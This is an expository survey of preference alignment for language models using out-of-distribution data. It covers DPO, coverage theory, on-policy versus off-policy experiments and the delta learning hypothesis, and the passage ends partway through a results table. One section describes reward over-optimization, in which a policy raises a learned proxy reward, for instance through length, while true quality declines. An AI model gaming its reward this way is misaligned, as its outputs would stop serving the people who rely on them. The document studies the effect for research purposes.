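# Using out-of-distribution data for preference alignment of large language models

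## Preference data and the ways it can be out of distribution

Preference alignment is a late stage in training a large language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. It follows pre-training, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. Preference alignment uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge has marked as better. The better response is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response drafts an apology with a new deadline, while the rejected one advises the student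 to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

Collecting such judgements is slow and expensive, so developers often reuse existing pairs. The responses in those pairs may come from other models, the prompts from other users, and the judgements from annotators with different standards. Such data are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different probability distribution than the one of interest. How much the mismatch matters depends on how the training method uses each pair.

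### From comparisons to a reward

Most methods start from a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response to a prompt a hidden score r, the reward, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, judges should pick A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, so comparisons can determine the differences between scores for responses to one prompt but not their absolute level. The scoring model also assumes that a single scale underlies all the judgments. Zeng and colleagues give a counterexample in which three judges rank three answers, from best to worst, as 3, 1, 2; 2, 3, 1; and 1, 2, 3. Each judge is consistent, but in the pooled data two thirds prefer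 answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

A reward model is a network that scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on preference pairs by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which teaches it to score the chosen response above the rejected one. They then use reinforcement learning, often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to train the language model to produce responses with higher scores. The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

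Reward alone would be a dangerous target, so the objective subtracts a penalty:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before preference training. The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. If the policy always gives the same response, the divergence is 0.69 when the reference model assigned that response a probability of one half, and 13.8 when it assigned one in a million. The constant β sets the weight of the KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in its answers. Distribution shift was therefore a known hazard of the method before anyone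 reused another model's data.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that everything sums to 1. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

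where π(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities of response y under the policy and the reference model. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, the extra term cancels. What remains, β log(π(y)/ref(y)), is the implicit reward, and putting it into the reward model's loss gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. With y⁺ for the chosen and y⁻ for the rejected response:

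loss = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/ref(y⁻)) )

In an example with one preference pair, β is 0.1 and logarithms are natural. The reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 to the chosen response and −38 to the rejected one, so the rejected response is about seven times as likely. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. After some training steps, the policy assigns log-probabilities of −38 and −41. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. The margin is now 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.474.

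The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength of

β × σ(implicit reward of y⁻ − implicit reward of y⁺)

For this pair, the σ factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 at the later step. If the policy had moved the same distance in the wrong direction, the factor would be 0.62, so pairs that the policy orders wrongly get more weight in the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this factor can cause the language model to degenerate.

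However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. A policy that gives −43 and −46 has lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and that of the rejected one by 8. The gap is still 5 and the loss is still 0.474, but the chosen response is now about twenty times less likely than before. Because probabilities sum to 1, the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) cites several groups that saw DPO lower the probability of chosen and rejected responses together. The central worry about preference data from elsewhere is whether the lost probability goes to good responses.

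### Three datasets

Much of the research on that worry uses the same few collections of pairs.

The AI company Anthropic released HH-RLHF in April 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers conversed with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at every turn. They picked the more helpful response on the helpfulness task and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour.

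For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (October 2023) gathered 63,967 instructions and had four models answer each one, picked at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to the small open model Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

For the safety paper *PKU-SafeRLHF* (June 2024), Ji, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on the public Alpaca instructions and collected the models' responses to 44,600 prompts, most of them machine-written. Human annotators, working jointly with an AI system, judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

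### Response, prompt and preference shift

Imagine a student who learns to write emails by studying marked pairs.

Response shift is a difference in who wrote the responses. If two experienced secretaries wrote all the emails in the pairs, the student learns which polished email is better but never learns that their own habitual opening is rude. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a similar problem with SafeRLHF, a dataset related to the PKU dataset. They trained a Llama-2 model of 7 billion parameters on the Alpaca instructions and then ran DPO on the safety pairs, after which only 55.4% of its answers were safe. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the preference dataset, which brought it closer to the pairs, DPO reached 71.8%. They attribute the gain to the smaller shift. That is plausible, but the extra step also trained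 the model on thousands of safe answers, which might have helped on its own.

Prompt shift is a difference in what was asked. The student has practised writing about late assignments and must now write to a landlord about a broken boiler. Results from Cui and colleagues suggest that the effect can vary widely between tasks. They trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three sets of human comparisons, then tested how well each predicted human verdicts. The added data raised accuracy on the tests that matched those three sets, from 66.8% to 74.0% on summaries and by 4.3 and 5.3 points on the other two. Accuracy was almost the same (65.1% against 65.2%) on WebGPT, a question-answering set on which neither model had trained. But the added sets also changed who wrote and judged the responses, so these gains do not measure prompt shift alone.

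Preference shift is a difference in what the annotators rewarded. In the email example, the emails and situations stay the same, but the marks come from a professor who likes brevity, while the student's own professor expects formality. This kind of shift can mislead a model as well as weaken the signal. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness scored far below chance when judging harmlessness, and vice versa. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score at chance. These models scored lower because the two goals can conflict, as when the helpful answer to a question about robbing a bank is the harmful one.

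Researchers can rarely measure any of these shifts exactly because they rarely know the distribution the model was trained on. Ji and colleagues note that pre-training data are hard to obtain, so researchers usually use fine-tuning data instead. When the model that wrote a dataset's responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the unavailable model.

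Studies therefore use proxies, such as which model wrote a response, the probability the reference model assigns to it, or, most crudely, the name of the dataset. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025), for instance, divides preference datasets into those whose responses come from a single model and those that mix responses from several. All of these proxies can mislead. Cui and colleagues added varied instructions to elicit distinct behaviour from each model, so a GPT-4 response in UltraFeedback may not resemble what GPT-4 would ordinarily write. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a long response tends to have a low probability because of its length unless the measure corrects for this. Changing the dataset usually causes all three shifts at once.

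### Coverage

Coverage is how far the data include the responses that the trained policy may produce. Xu and colleagues devised a small example of what happens without it. A prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives answers 1 and 2 a probability of one half each and answer 3 none. The dataset holds a single pair, in which the judge preferred answer 1 to answer 2. If the policy gives those two answers the probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

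log(1 + (b/a)^β)

This reaches its minimum of zero as soon as b is 0, whatever a may be, so long as it is above 0. Call that value α. The remaining 1 − α belongs to answer 3:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Any policy that minimises the DPO loss | α | 0 | 1 − α |
| The same with α = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

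With α = 0.05, training fully meets its objective, but the model puts 95% of the probability on an answer that nobody judged. Reinforcement learning cannot produce this result, because the reference model gives answer 3 zero probability, so putting any probability on it makes the KL penalty infinite. Zeng and colleagues conclude that DPO should not be used where the preference pairs cover the possible answers poorly.

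The three-answer example shows that a bad policy can minimise the loss, but not whether training would find it. Song and colleagues add that the example lets the implicit reward be wrong by any amount and needs a judge who always gives the same verdict on a pair, which under the Bradley-Terry model means infinite differences in reward. They then prove a stricter version, in which the implicit reward is too low by only a small amount δ on each of answers 1 and 2. Both probabilities then shrink by a factor of e^(−δ/β), and the remainder goes to answer 3. With δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, answer 3 receives 9.5% of the total probability. The penalty is again infinite, even though the implicit reward fits the data almost perfectly.

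Both constructions need an answer to which the reference model assigns zero probability, but real language models assign every string at least a little. Xu and colleagues tested a milder case, in which the reference probability was not zero, using small networks with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that the preference pairs did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such responses low. At least at toy scale, then, DPO can shift probability to uncovered responses even when the reference model already gives them some.

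Probability that leaves the judged answers can also move to a better one. In another example by Song and colleagues, two features describe three answers. Answer 1 has only the first feature, answer 3 has only the second, and answer 2 has half of each. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third. Suppose judges prefer answer 2 to answer 1. To fit that preference, a policy that scores answers by their features must give the second feature more weight than the first, and answer 3 has the most of it. A moderate step in that direction gives the answers probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both judged answers become less likely, and answer 3, which was never judged, becomes the most likely. If judges do like the second feature, this is the right result, and the policy has learned about an answer the dataset never contained. If answer 2 won for some other reason, the policy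 has moved in a bad direction. The disagreement about using out-of-distribution data is largely about which case is more common.

A formal measure of coverage builds on the importance weight, which is the ratio of an item's probability under the target distribution to its probability under the distribution it came from. Suppose 80% of the pairs in a dataset concern coding and 20% concern medicine, while users ask about each equally often. Each coding pair gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each medical pair gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If a reward model errs on 10% of the coding pairs and 40% of the medical pairs, its average error rate over the dataset is 16%, but the weighted average is 25%, which is the rate users would encounter. If only 1% of the pairs were medical, each would have a weight of 50, and a few careless labels could distort the average. If there were no medical pairs, weighting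 could not account for errors on medical questions.

Song and colleagues define coverage by C, the largest ratio between a policy's probability for a response and the data's. When C is small, any response the policy is likely to produce is also reasonably likely in the data. They prove that DPO can guarantee a good result only if C is finite for every policy, whereas reinforcement learning with bounded rewards needs a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. In both cases the possible shortfall grows in proportion to C. Their remedy, HyPO, trains on the existing preference pairs with the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses from the policy. On a summarisation task with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, it cut the divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries from 42.2% to 46.4%.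 These modest gains required no new preference judgements.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use a related measure based on features of the responses, which can be far smaller than the largest ratio. They show that, in the worst case, the error of any method that learns from n fixed pairs falls no faster than C/n, so ten times worse coverage requires ten times as many pairs for the same error. When another language model wrote the responses, C measures how well that model covers the ideal policy. Off-policy data, which come from any source other than the model in training, may therefore cover the target better or worse than the model's own samples. The next section describes experiments that compare the two.

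### Weaker teachers and over-optimization

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from labels or data from a weaker one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, describe the aim as using a weak signal to bring out abilities that the strong model already has. They call the weak supervision data itself "out-of-distribution" and note that training a strong model on all of it commonly makes the model worse.

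Part of that damage is over-optimization. A learned reward is a stand-in for what people actually want, and a policy can raise the stand-in while the real thing declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) made this measurable with a synthetic arrangement in which a fixed "gold" reward model plays the part of the human judges. A second reward model learns from the gold model's verdicts, a policy optimises against the second, and the gold model scores the outcome. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward follows

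d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. It climbs at first, peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and then falls.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Length is the standard example of a spurious feature, a surface property that predicts which response the judge chose without making the response better.

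The amount of preference data limits how far a policy can safely move from the reference policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Gains therefore grow very slowly with data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which doubles the divergence worth allowing and raises the best possible gain by about 40%. The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, so comparisons give no information about responses outside the data. That is a harsh assumption for language, where responses share features. Even so, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model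 and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The reference policy wrote all the responses in those experiments, so the limit applies even to data with no response shift at the start.

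## A model's own responses against responses from other models

On-policy data are responses sampled from the model in training. They remove response shift, but developers have to generate and judge new responses each time the model changes, whereas they can reuse existing pairs without this work. Many developers still use on-policy data because repeated rounds of DPO on fresh samples have beaten ordinary DPO on several benchmarks. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether every model benefits and found one that gained more than twice as much from other models' responses as from its own.

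### Two rounds of training

The experiment used three models at different stages of training. Meta had already given Llama-3-8B-Instruct supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Zephyr-7B had gone through only supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had only been pre-trained, and the researchers fine-tuned it on UltraChat themselves.

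Each model then went through two rounds of DPO, with every combination of off-policy and on-policy rounds. In an off-policy round, it trained on the responses in UltraFeedback, which come from a pool of 17 models. In an on-policy round, it trained on two new responses that it wrote to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair, replacing GPT-4's original verdicts. The prompts and the judge were therefore the same in both kinds of round, and only the source of the responses differed.

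The outcome measure is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. A version of GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers from GPT-4, and a statistical correction removes the advantage of long answers.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
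| On-policy | None | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from UltraFeedback's. After an off-policy round, however, Zephyr also did better with its own responses. Zephyr scored 33.28 when trained on off-policy and then on-policy data, but only 22.22 in the reverse order.

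Phi-2's results are too close together to be strong evidence. If each of the 805 comparisons were a plain win or loss, a win rate of 5% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the paper gives no error bars. Zephyr's first-round gain is far too large to be explained by that kind of noise, though some of it may reflect fuller answers. The average answer more than doubled in length after off-policy training and grew by about half after on-policy training, and the length correction may not remove the whole effect of fuller answers on the win rate.

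### Diversity first, quality later

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model's responses are mostly poor, so comparing two of them reveals little about what the judge likes. They argue that the model needs diverse data at this stage and learns more from a range of other models' responses. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the model can already produce good responses, so it needs high-quality data and gains more from comparing those responses.

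The table alone cannot establish this, because UltraFeedback's responses differ from Zephyr's own in source, diversity and quality at once. The researchers therefore built a third dataset, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses to each prompt and PairRM labelled them. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but like Zephyr's own pairs they come from a single model. The gains in win rate were as follows:

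| Who wrote the responses | Gain from the starting model | Gain after an off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's pool | 12.65 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3 | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.58 | 12.51 |

In the first round, Llama-3's responses helped Zephyr about as little as Zephyr's own responses did, so UltraFeedback was not useful simply because it was off-policy. Response quality does not explain its usefulness either, since GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random response from the Llama-3 set to UltraFeedback's chosen response 58.84% of the time, after correction for length.

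The remaining explanation is diversity, but the researchers measured it oddly. For each pair, they took the difference between the log-probabilities that a model in training assigned to the chosen and rejected responses. The average difference fluctuated widely for UltraFeedback and stayed near zero for the Llama-3 pairs. This measures how much the two responses in a pair differ, not how varied the dataset is. UltraFeedback pairs the best of four models' responses with one of the other three, whereas each Llama-3 pair consists of two samples from one model. PairRM may often have had to choose between Llama-3 responses of nearly equal quality. Zephyr may have benefited more from clear contrasts with reliable labels than from variety.

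In the second round, Zephyr gained four points more from its own responses than from Llama-3's, although Llama-3 had the higher win rate at that stage (24.59 against 20.77). Better quality is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. On-policy data probably has some benefit beyond quality and contrast.

### The boundary measurement

A developer would want to know which stage a model has reached before paying for training. The boundary measurement estimates this in four steps:

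1. Take 2,000 prompts for which the off-policy dataset has two responses.
2. Have the current model write two responses to each.
3. Use the preference model to compare each new response with each existing one, which makes four comparisons per prompt and 8,000 in all.
4. If the existing responses win more often, train on the existing pairs. Otherwise, train on the model's own.

The whole procedure takes about 3.2% as much compute as one pass through the training data. To justify it, the researchers treat each source of text as a ranking, in which a response ranks higher if the source is more likely to produce it. The better source to train on is then the one whose ranking agrees more often with the judge's. The researchers assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's responses. Under that assumption, the model's ranking agrees with the judge's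 exactly when the judge prefers the model's response, so counting wins is enough to identify the better source.

The score is the share of comparisons that the model's own responses win, with 0.5 as the boundary. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite fraction, which contradicts both the algorithm and the results.) Llama-3 scored between 0.62 and 0.69 at its three starting points, and Phi-2 between 0.23 and 0.25. Zephyr scored 0.40 at first and 0.66 after an off-policy round, which matches the change in which data helped it more. After an on-policy round it scored 0.58, yet it then gained more from UltraFeedback (8.5 points) than from its own responses (5.5).

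The researchers attribute this miss to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of length-controlled comparisons under GPT-4 Turbo. But the score was supposed to detect low quality. The two figures differ partly because they come from different judge models and partly because GPT-4 Turbo compared Zephyr's responses only with UltraFeedback's chosen ones.

With two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the rule picked the better source at 14 of 15 starting points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because off-policy data was better every time for Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia. A cruder rule, which uses off-policy data when the win rate is below 15% and on-policy data otherwise, is right at all 15. That rule was chosen with the results already known, whereas the boundary of 0.5 follows from the theory. Still, the experiments cannot show that the measurement does more than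 separate weak models from strong ones.

They also repeated the first three models' runs with SLiC-HF, an older method that trains on preference pairs with a different loss. Most of the results followed the same pattern, but Llama-3 fell from 28.88 to 12.66 when it trained on its own responses after an off-policy round, even though this was the better choice according to the score of 0.66.

The experiment establishes that a model's own responses are not always the best data for training it. The evidence for two general stages is weaker. The first three models differ in size, pre-training and fine-tuning all at once, and only Zephyr crossed the boundary. PairRM supplied both the training labels and the boundary scores, so a systematic error in its judgments would affect both. UltraFeedback was the only ready-made dataset, and its responses date from 2023. Most newer models would probably write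 better ones, in which case the rule would have them train on their own samples from the start. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness, and safety training, which a later section covers, can follow a different pattern.

### Fresh responses and coverage

The coverage theory of Kim and colleagues explains why each on-policy round can improve on the one before. Poor coverage in a fixed set of pairs slows learning throughout training. If each round instead uses fresh pairs from the current policy, a large enough first batch moves the policy into a region around the ideal policy where every policy covers the ideal one better than the starting model did. The next batch therefore contains more information per pair and produces a closer estimate. The distance to the ideal policy shrinks by a constant factor in each round until it reaches a floor that depends on the batch size.

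Let ε be the acceptable error in the policy's parameters, R a limit on how far the ideal parameters lie from the starting ones, and C the coverage measure, which is large when coverage is poor. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic terms, the two approaches need about this many pairs:

fixed pairs: C/ε²

fresh pairs in each round: the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε)

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is a million fixed pairs compared with about 39,000 fresh ones. The proof assumes that the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the policy scores responses by a weighted sum of known features.

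This result has limited bearing on Zephyr for two reasons. First, the initial batch must contain roughly C pairs under either approach. If a model almost never produces a good response, C is enormous, and sampling from that model cannot start the improvement with a reasonable number of samples. Second, the result compares fresh and old samples from the same model, whereas UltraFeedback draws on a large pool of models that might well cover good responses better than Zephyr does.

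Kim and colleagues prove that suitable off-policy data can remove the dependence on C. In their design, half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution computed before training. That distribution spreads its prompts and responses over the features so that no response's reward remains very uncertain. Two rounds are then enough, with a number of pairs proportional to the number of features. Calculating the distribution requires covering every possible prompt, so the method is not yet practical for language models, but the result gives a theoretical reason to combine broad external data with a model's own responses.

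The theory keeps the original model as the reference throughout, but Sun, Li and colleagues reset the reference at the start of each round in their two-round experiment. If each round is solved perfectly, it applies the factor e^(r/β) again. Over many rounds, this would concentrate all the probability on the single highest-reward response, though two rounds are unlikely to have that effect.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, compare fresh and old samples more directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model with a loss that fits differences in reward instead of yes-or-no verdicts. They treated the scores of a large NVIDIA reward model as ground truth in both training and evaluation. The trained model beat the starting model on 70.2% of test prompts when the four responses per prompt were sampled in advance from the starting model, and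 on 78.6% when responses were sampled afresh during training. In a separate run of three DPO rounds, with new responses before each, the win rate rose from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0%. The later rounds also used new prompts, so better coverage may not explain the whole rise.

These gains depended on having the true judge score the new responses. When the researchers replaced it with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, the version with new responses had a win rate of only 57.3%. A developer who has old pairs but no good judge may do better to train on the pairs directly.

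### The quality of the chosen response

In the two-stage account, quality is the main factor only in the second stage. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, find that the quality of the chosen response is the main factor in general. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained only with supervised fine-tuning and had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five responses from various models and ranked them with a reward model.

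Raising the chosen response from second-worst to best lifted the win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected response was always the worst one. Changing the rejected response while always choosing the best one moved the win rate only between 33.6 and 36.5. A further test widened the quality gap by changing only the rejected responses, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Using better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

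Their theory suggests why. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y) ∝ ref(y) × (chosen(y)/rejected(y))^(1/β)

where chosen(y) and rejected(y) are the probabilities of response y in those distributions. Two sets of rejected responses can differ greatly and still lead to similar policies, provided they differ only where chosen responses are rare. If the two distributions are almost the same, however, the ratio is close to 1 everywhere and the policy learns nothing.

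That last condition may explain why this result differs from Zephyr's first round, where the better responses from Llama-3 helped less than UltraFeedback's. Pan and colleagues always paired responses that visibly differed in quality, with an average gap of at least 1.3 points on their reward model's scale. The contrast between two random samples from Llama-3 may have been too small for response quality to dominate.

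Another experiment shows how much a model can learn from other models' good responses alone. It kept the best responses as the chosen ones and sampled the rejected ones from the policy during training. The win rate reached 37.6, compared with 35.8 for imitating the same chosen responses with no rejected ones.

Adding some of the model's own (on-policy) responses still helped. Making 10% of the dataset on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case, and with good chosen responses the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by about two points.

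Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, compared the sources across more training methods. They tuned DPO and three other methods on two models and two datasets, and treated the distribution shift as a setting to optimise. Training either began with supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's chosen responses or skipped that step. It then used one of three kinds of pair: the dataset's own, the best and worst of six responses from the model, or two random responses from those six. That makes six settings. (The paper calls the model's own responses "off-policy" because the model wrote them before preference training began.)

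The best source of responses depended on the dataset. Magpie-Air contains responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was stronger than either starting model, and these responses gave the selected result in seven of eight combinations of model and method. UltraFeedback's responses were worse than what the starting models could write, and the models' own responses did better in seven of eight combinations. The first step, imitating the chosen responses, confirmed this difference in quality for the Llama starting model. It raised the model's average reward from 0.152 to 0.165 on Magpie-Air and lowered it from 0.129 to 0.122 on UltraFeedback.

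Part of the UltraFeedback result may come from preference shift, because the reward model that scored the final answers also labelled the models' own pairs but not UltraFeedback's original pairs. Preference shift cannot explain the whole result, though. Two of the four methods used that reward model's scores in training in every setting, and they also did better with the models' own responses in three of four cases. The reversal between datasets is hard to dismiss, even though Matrenok and colleagues selected each winner after trying many settings and some margins were small.

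A developer can begin by comparing the dataset's chosen responses with the model's own responses. If the dataset's responses are clearly better, being off-policy is a poor reason to discard them. Pairs written by weaker models, which the next section covers, are a harder case for this rule.

### Changing only the prompts

All of these comparisons hold the prompts fixed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues did the opposite and isolated prompt shift. The same Llama-3 model wrote the responses for two datasets, and the same reward model judged them. One dataset used real user prompts from a chatbot collection called LMSYS, on which the model had also done its supervised fine-tuning. The other used machine-written prompts. The win rates below are against the starting model, with 95% confidence intervals over three runs:

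| Training prompts | Tested on LMSYS prompts | Tested on AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 |
| Machine-written | 67.3 ± 1.0 | 73.3 ± 1.1 |

On the test that matched the real prompts, training on those prompts beat training on machine-written ones by only about three points. A model with no improvement would score 50, so the machine-written prompts still produced 84% of the gain. On AlpacaEval, which matched neither training set, the machine-written prompts did slightly better. The intervals for those win rates overlap, though the average rewards differ by more than their intervals (5.635 ± 0.015 against 5.600 ± 0.006). Real prompts were therefore better for users like those who wrote them, but not in general. Both datasets covered broad conversation, and the loss could be much larger when moving from chat to medicine or law.

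### Improbable responses and vanishing gradients

In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train models that answer questions about images, using pairs that the model generates itself. They argue that DPO can barely learn from a chosen response that is extremely improbable under the reference model. As the reference probability approaches zero, they reason, the implicit reward grows without limit, so the pair's weight in the gradient (the σ factor) falls to zero and the most informative examples have no effect. This argument against off-policy data would make Zephyr's first round very hard to explain.

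The derivation lowers the reference probability while holding the policy's probability fixed, which isn't possible at the start of standard DPO because the policy and reference model are identical. The weight at that point is exactly one half, whether the chosen response has a log-probability of −40 or −4,000.

The weight can approach zero only after the policy has learned the pair. With β = 0.1, a weight of 0.01 requires a gap of 4.6 between the implicit rewards, or 46 between the log-ratios. This means the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's must have grown by a factor of about 10²⁰ since training began.

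This weight multiplies the gradients of the log-probabilities, which do not vanish either. For a single token with probability p, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the token's own raw score is 1 − p, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.999 for one with probability 0.001. Improbable tokens therefore tend to produce larger updates, and the greater danger is that those updates have unwanted effects on other responses.

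Zhang and colleagues argue more convincingly that the KL penalty rules out responses that the reference model would never produce. A weaker version of this holds for real language models, because the ideal policy can only multiply the reference model's probabilities. With β = 0.1 and a reward advantage of 1 over all other responses, the factor e^(r/β) is about 22,000. A response with an initial probability of one in a million would rise to about 2%, while one at one in a trillion would remain negligible. The penalised objective can therefore keep an excellent response rare even when the gradient is large enough to learn from.

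Their definition of on-policy data, a reference probability above some small constant, would also be hard to apply to long text. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so a fixed cut-off would tend to reject long responses even when the model had just written them.

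## Pairs from weaker models that improve a stronger one

Imitating a dataset's chosen responses usually makes a model worse if they are worse than what it already writes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) argues that preference training on such data can still improve the model. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and the model can learn something useful from that difference even when both responses are poor. Similarly, someone who writes good emails can learn to propose a new deadline by comparing two clumsy emails, if only the better one does so.

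Their formal version uses a utility μ(x, y) for response y to prompt x, which can stand for human approval or anything else a developer wants to increase. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with μ(x, y⁺) > μ(x, y⁻), that meet two conditions:

1. **Low absolute utility.** μ(x, y⁺) is no higher than the model's current capability, so supervised fine-tuning on y⁺ harms the model or at best does not help.
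2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair improves the model beyond μ(x, y⁺).

The claim is only that some preference pairs from weaker models can improve a stronger model. One dataset that works supports this claim, even if others fail. How often such pairs occur and how a developer could recognise them are separate questions.

### Three small experiments

Geng and colleagues first filtered UltraFeedback. They removed every response from a model that scored above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. That left 14 models, of which the best, Vicuna-33B, scored 1091. They then trained two stronger models on what remained, either by imitating the chosen responses or by running DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

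| Model | Before training | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The larger model gained only 0.6 points, but it lost 7.8 when trained to imitate the same chosen responses. The pilot still relied on a strong judge, GPT-4.

The second experiment replaced quality with the number of bold headings in a response, which is easy to count. When asked for bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. The researchers had the same model write responses with an exact number of headings and trained it on 16,384 examples of each kind.

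| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitating responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
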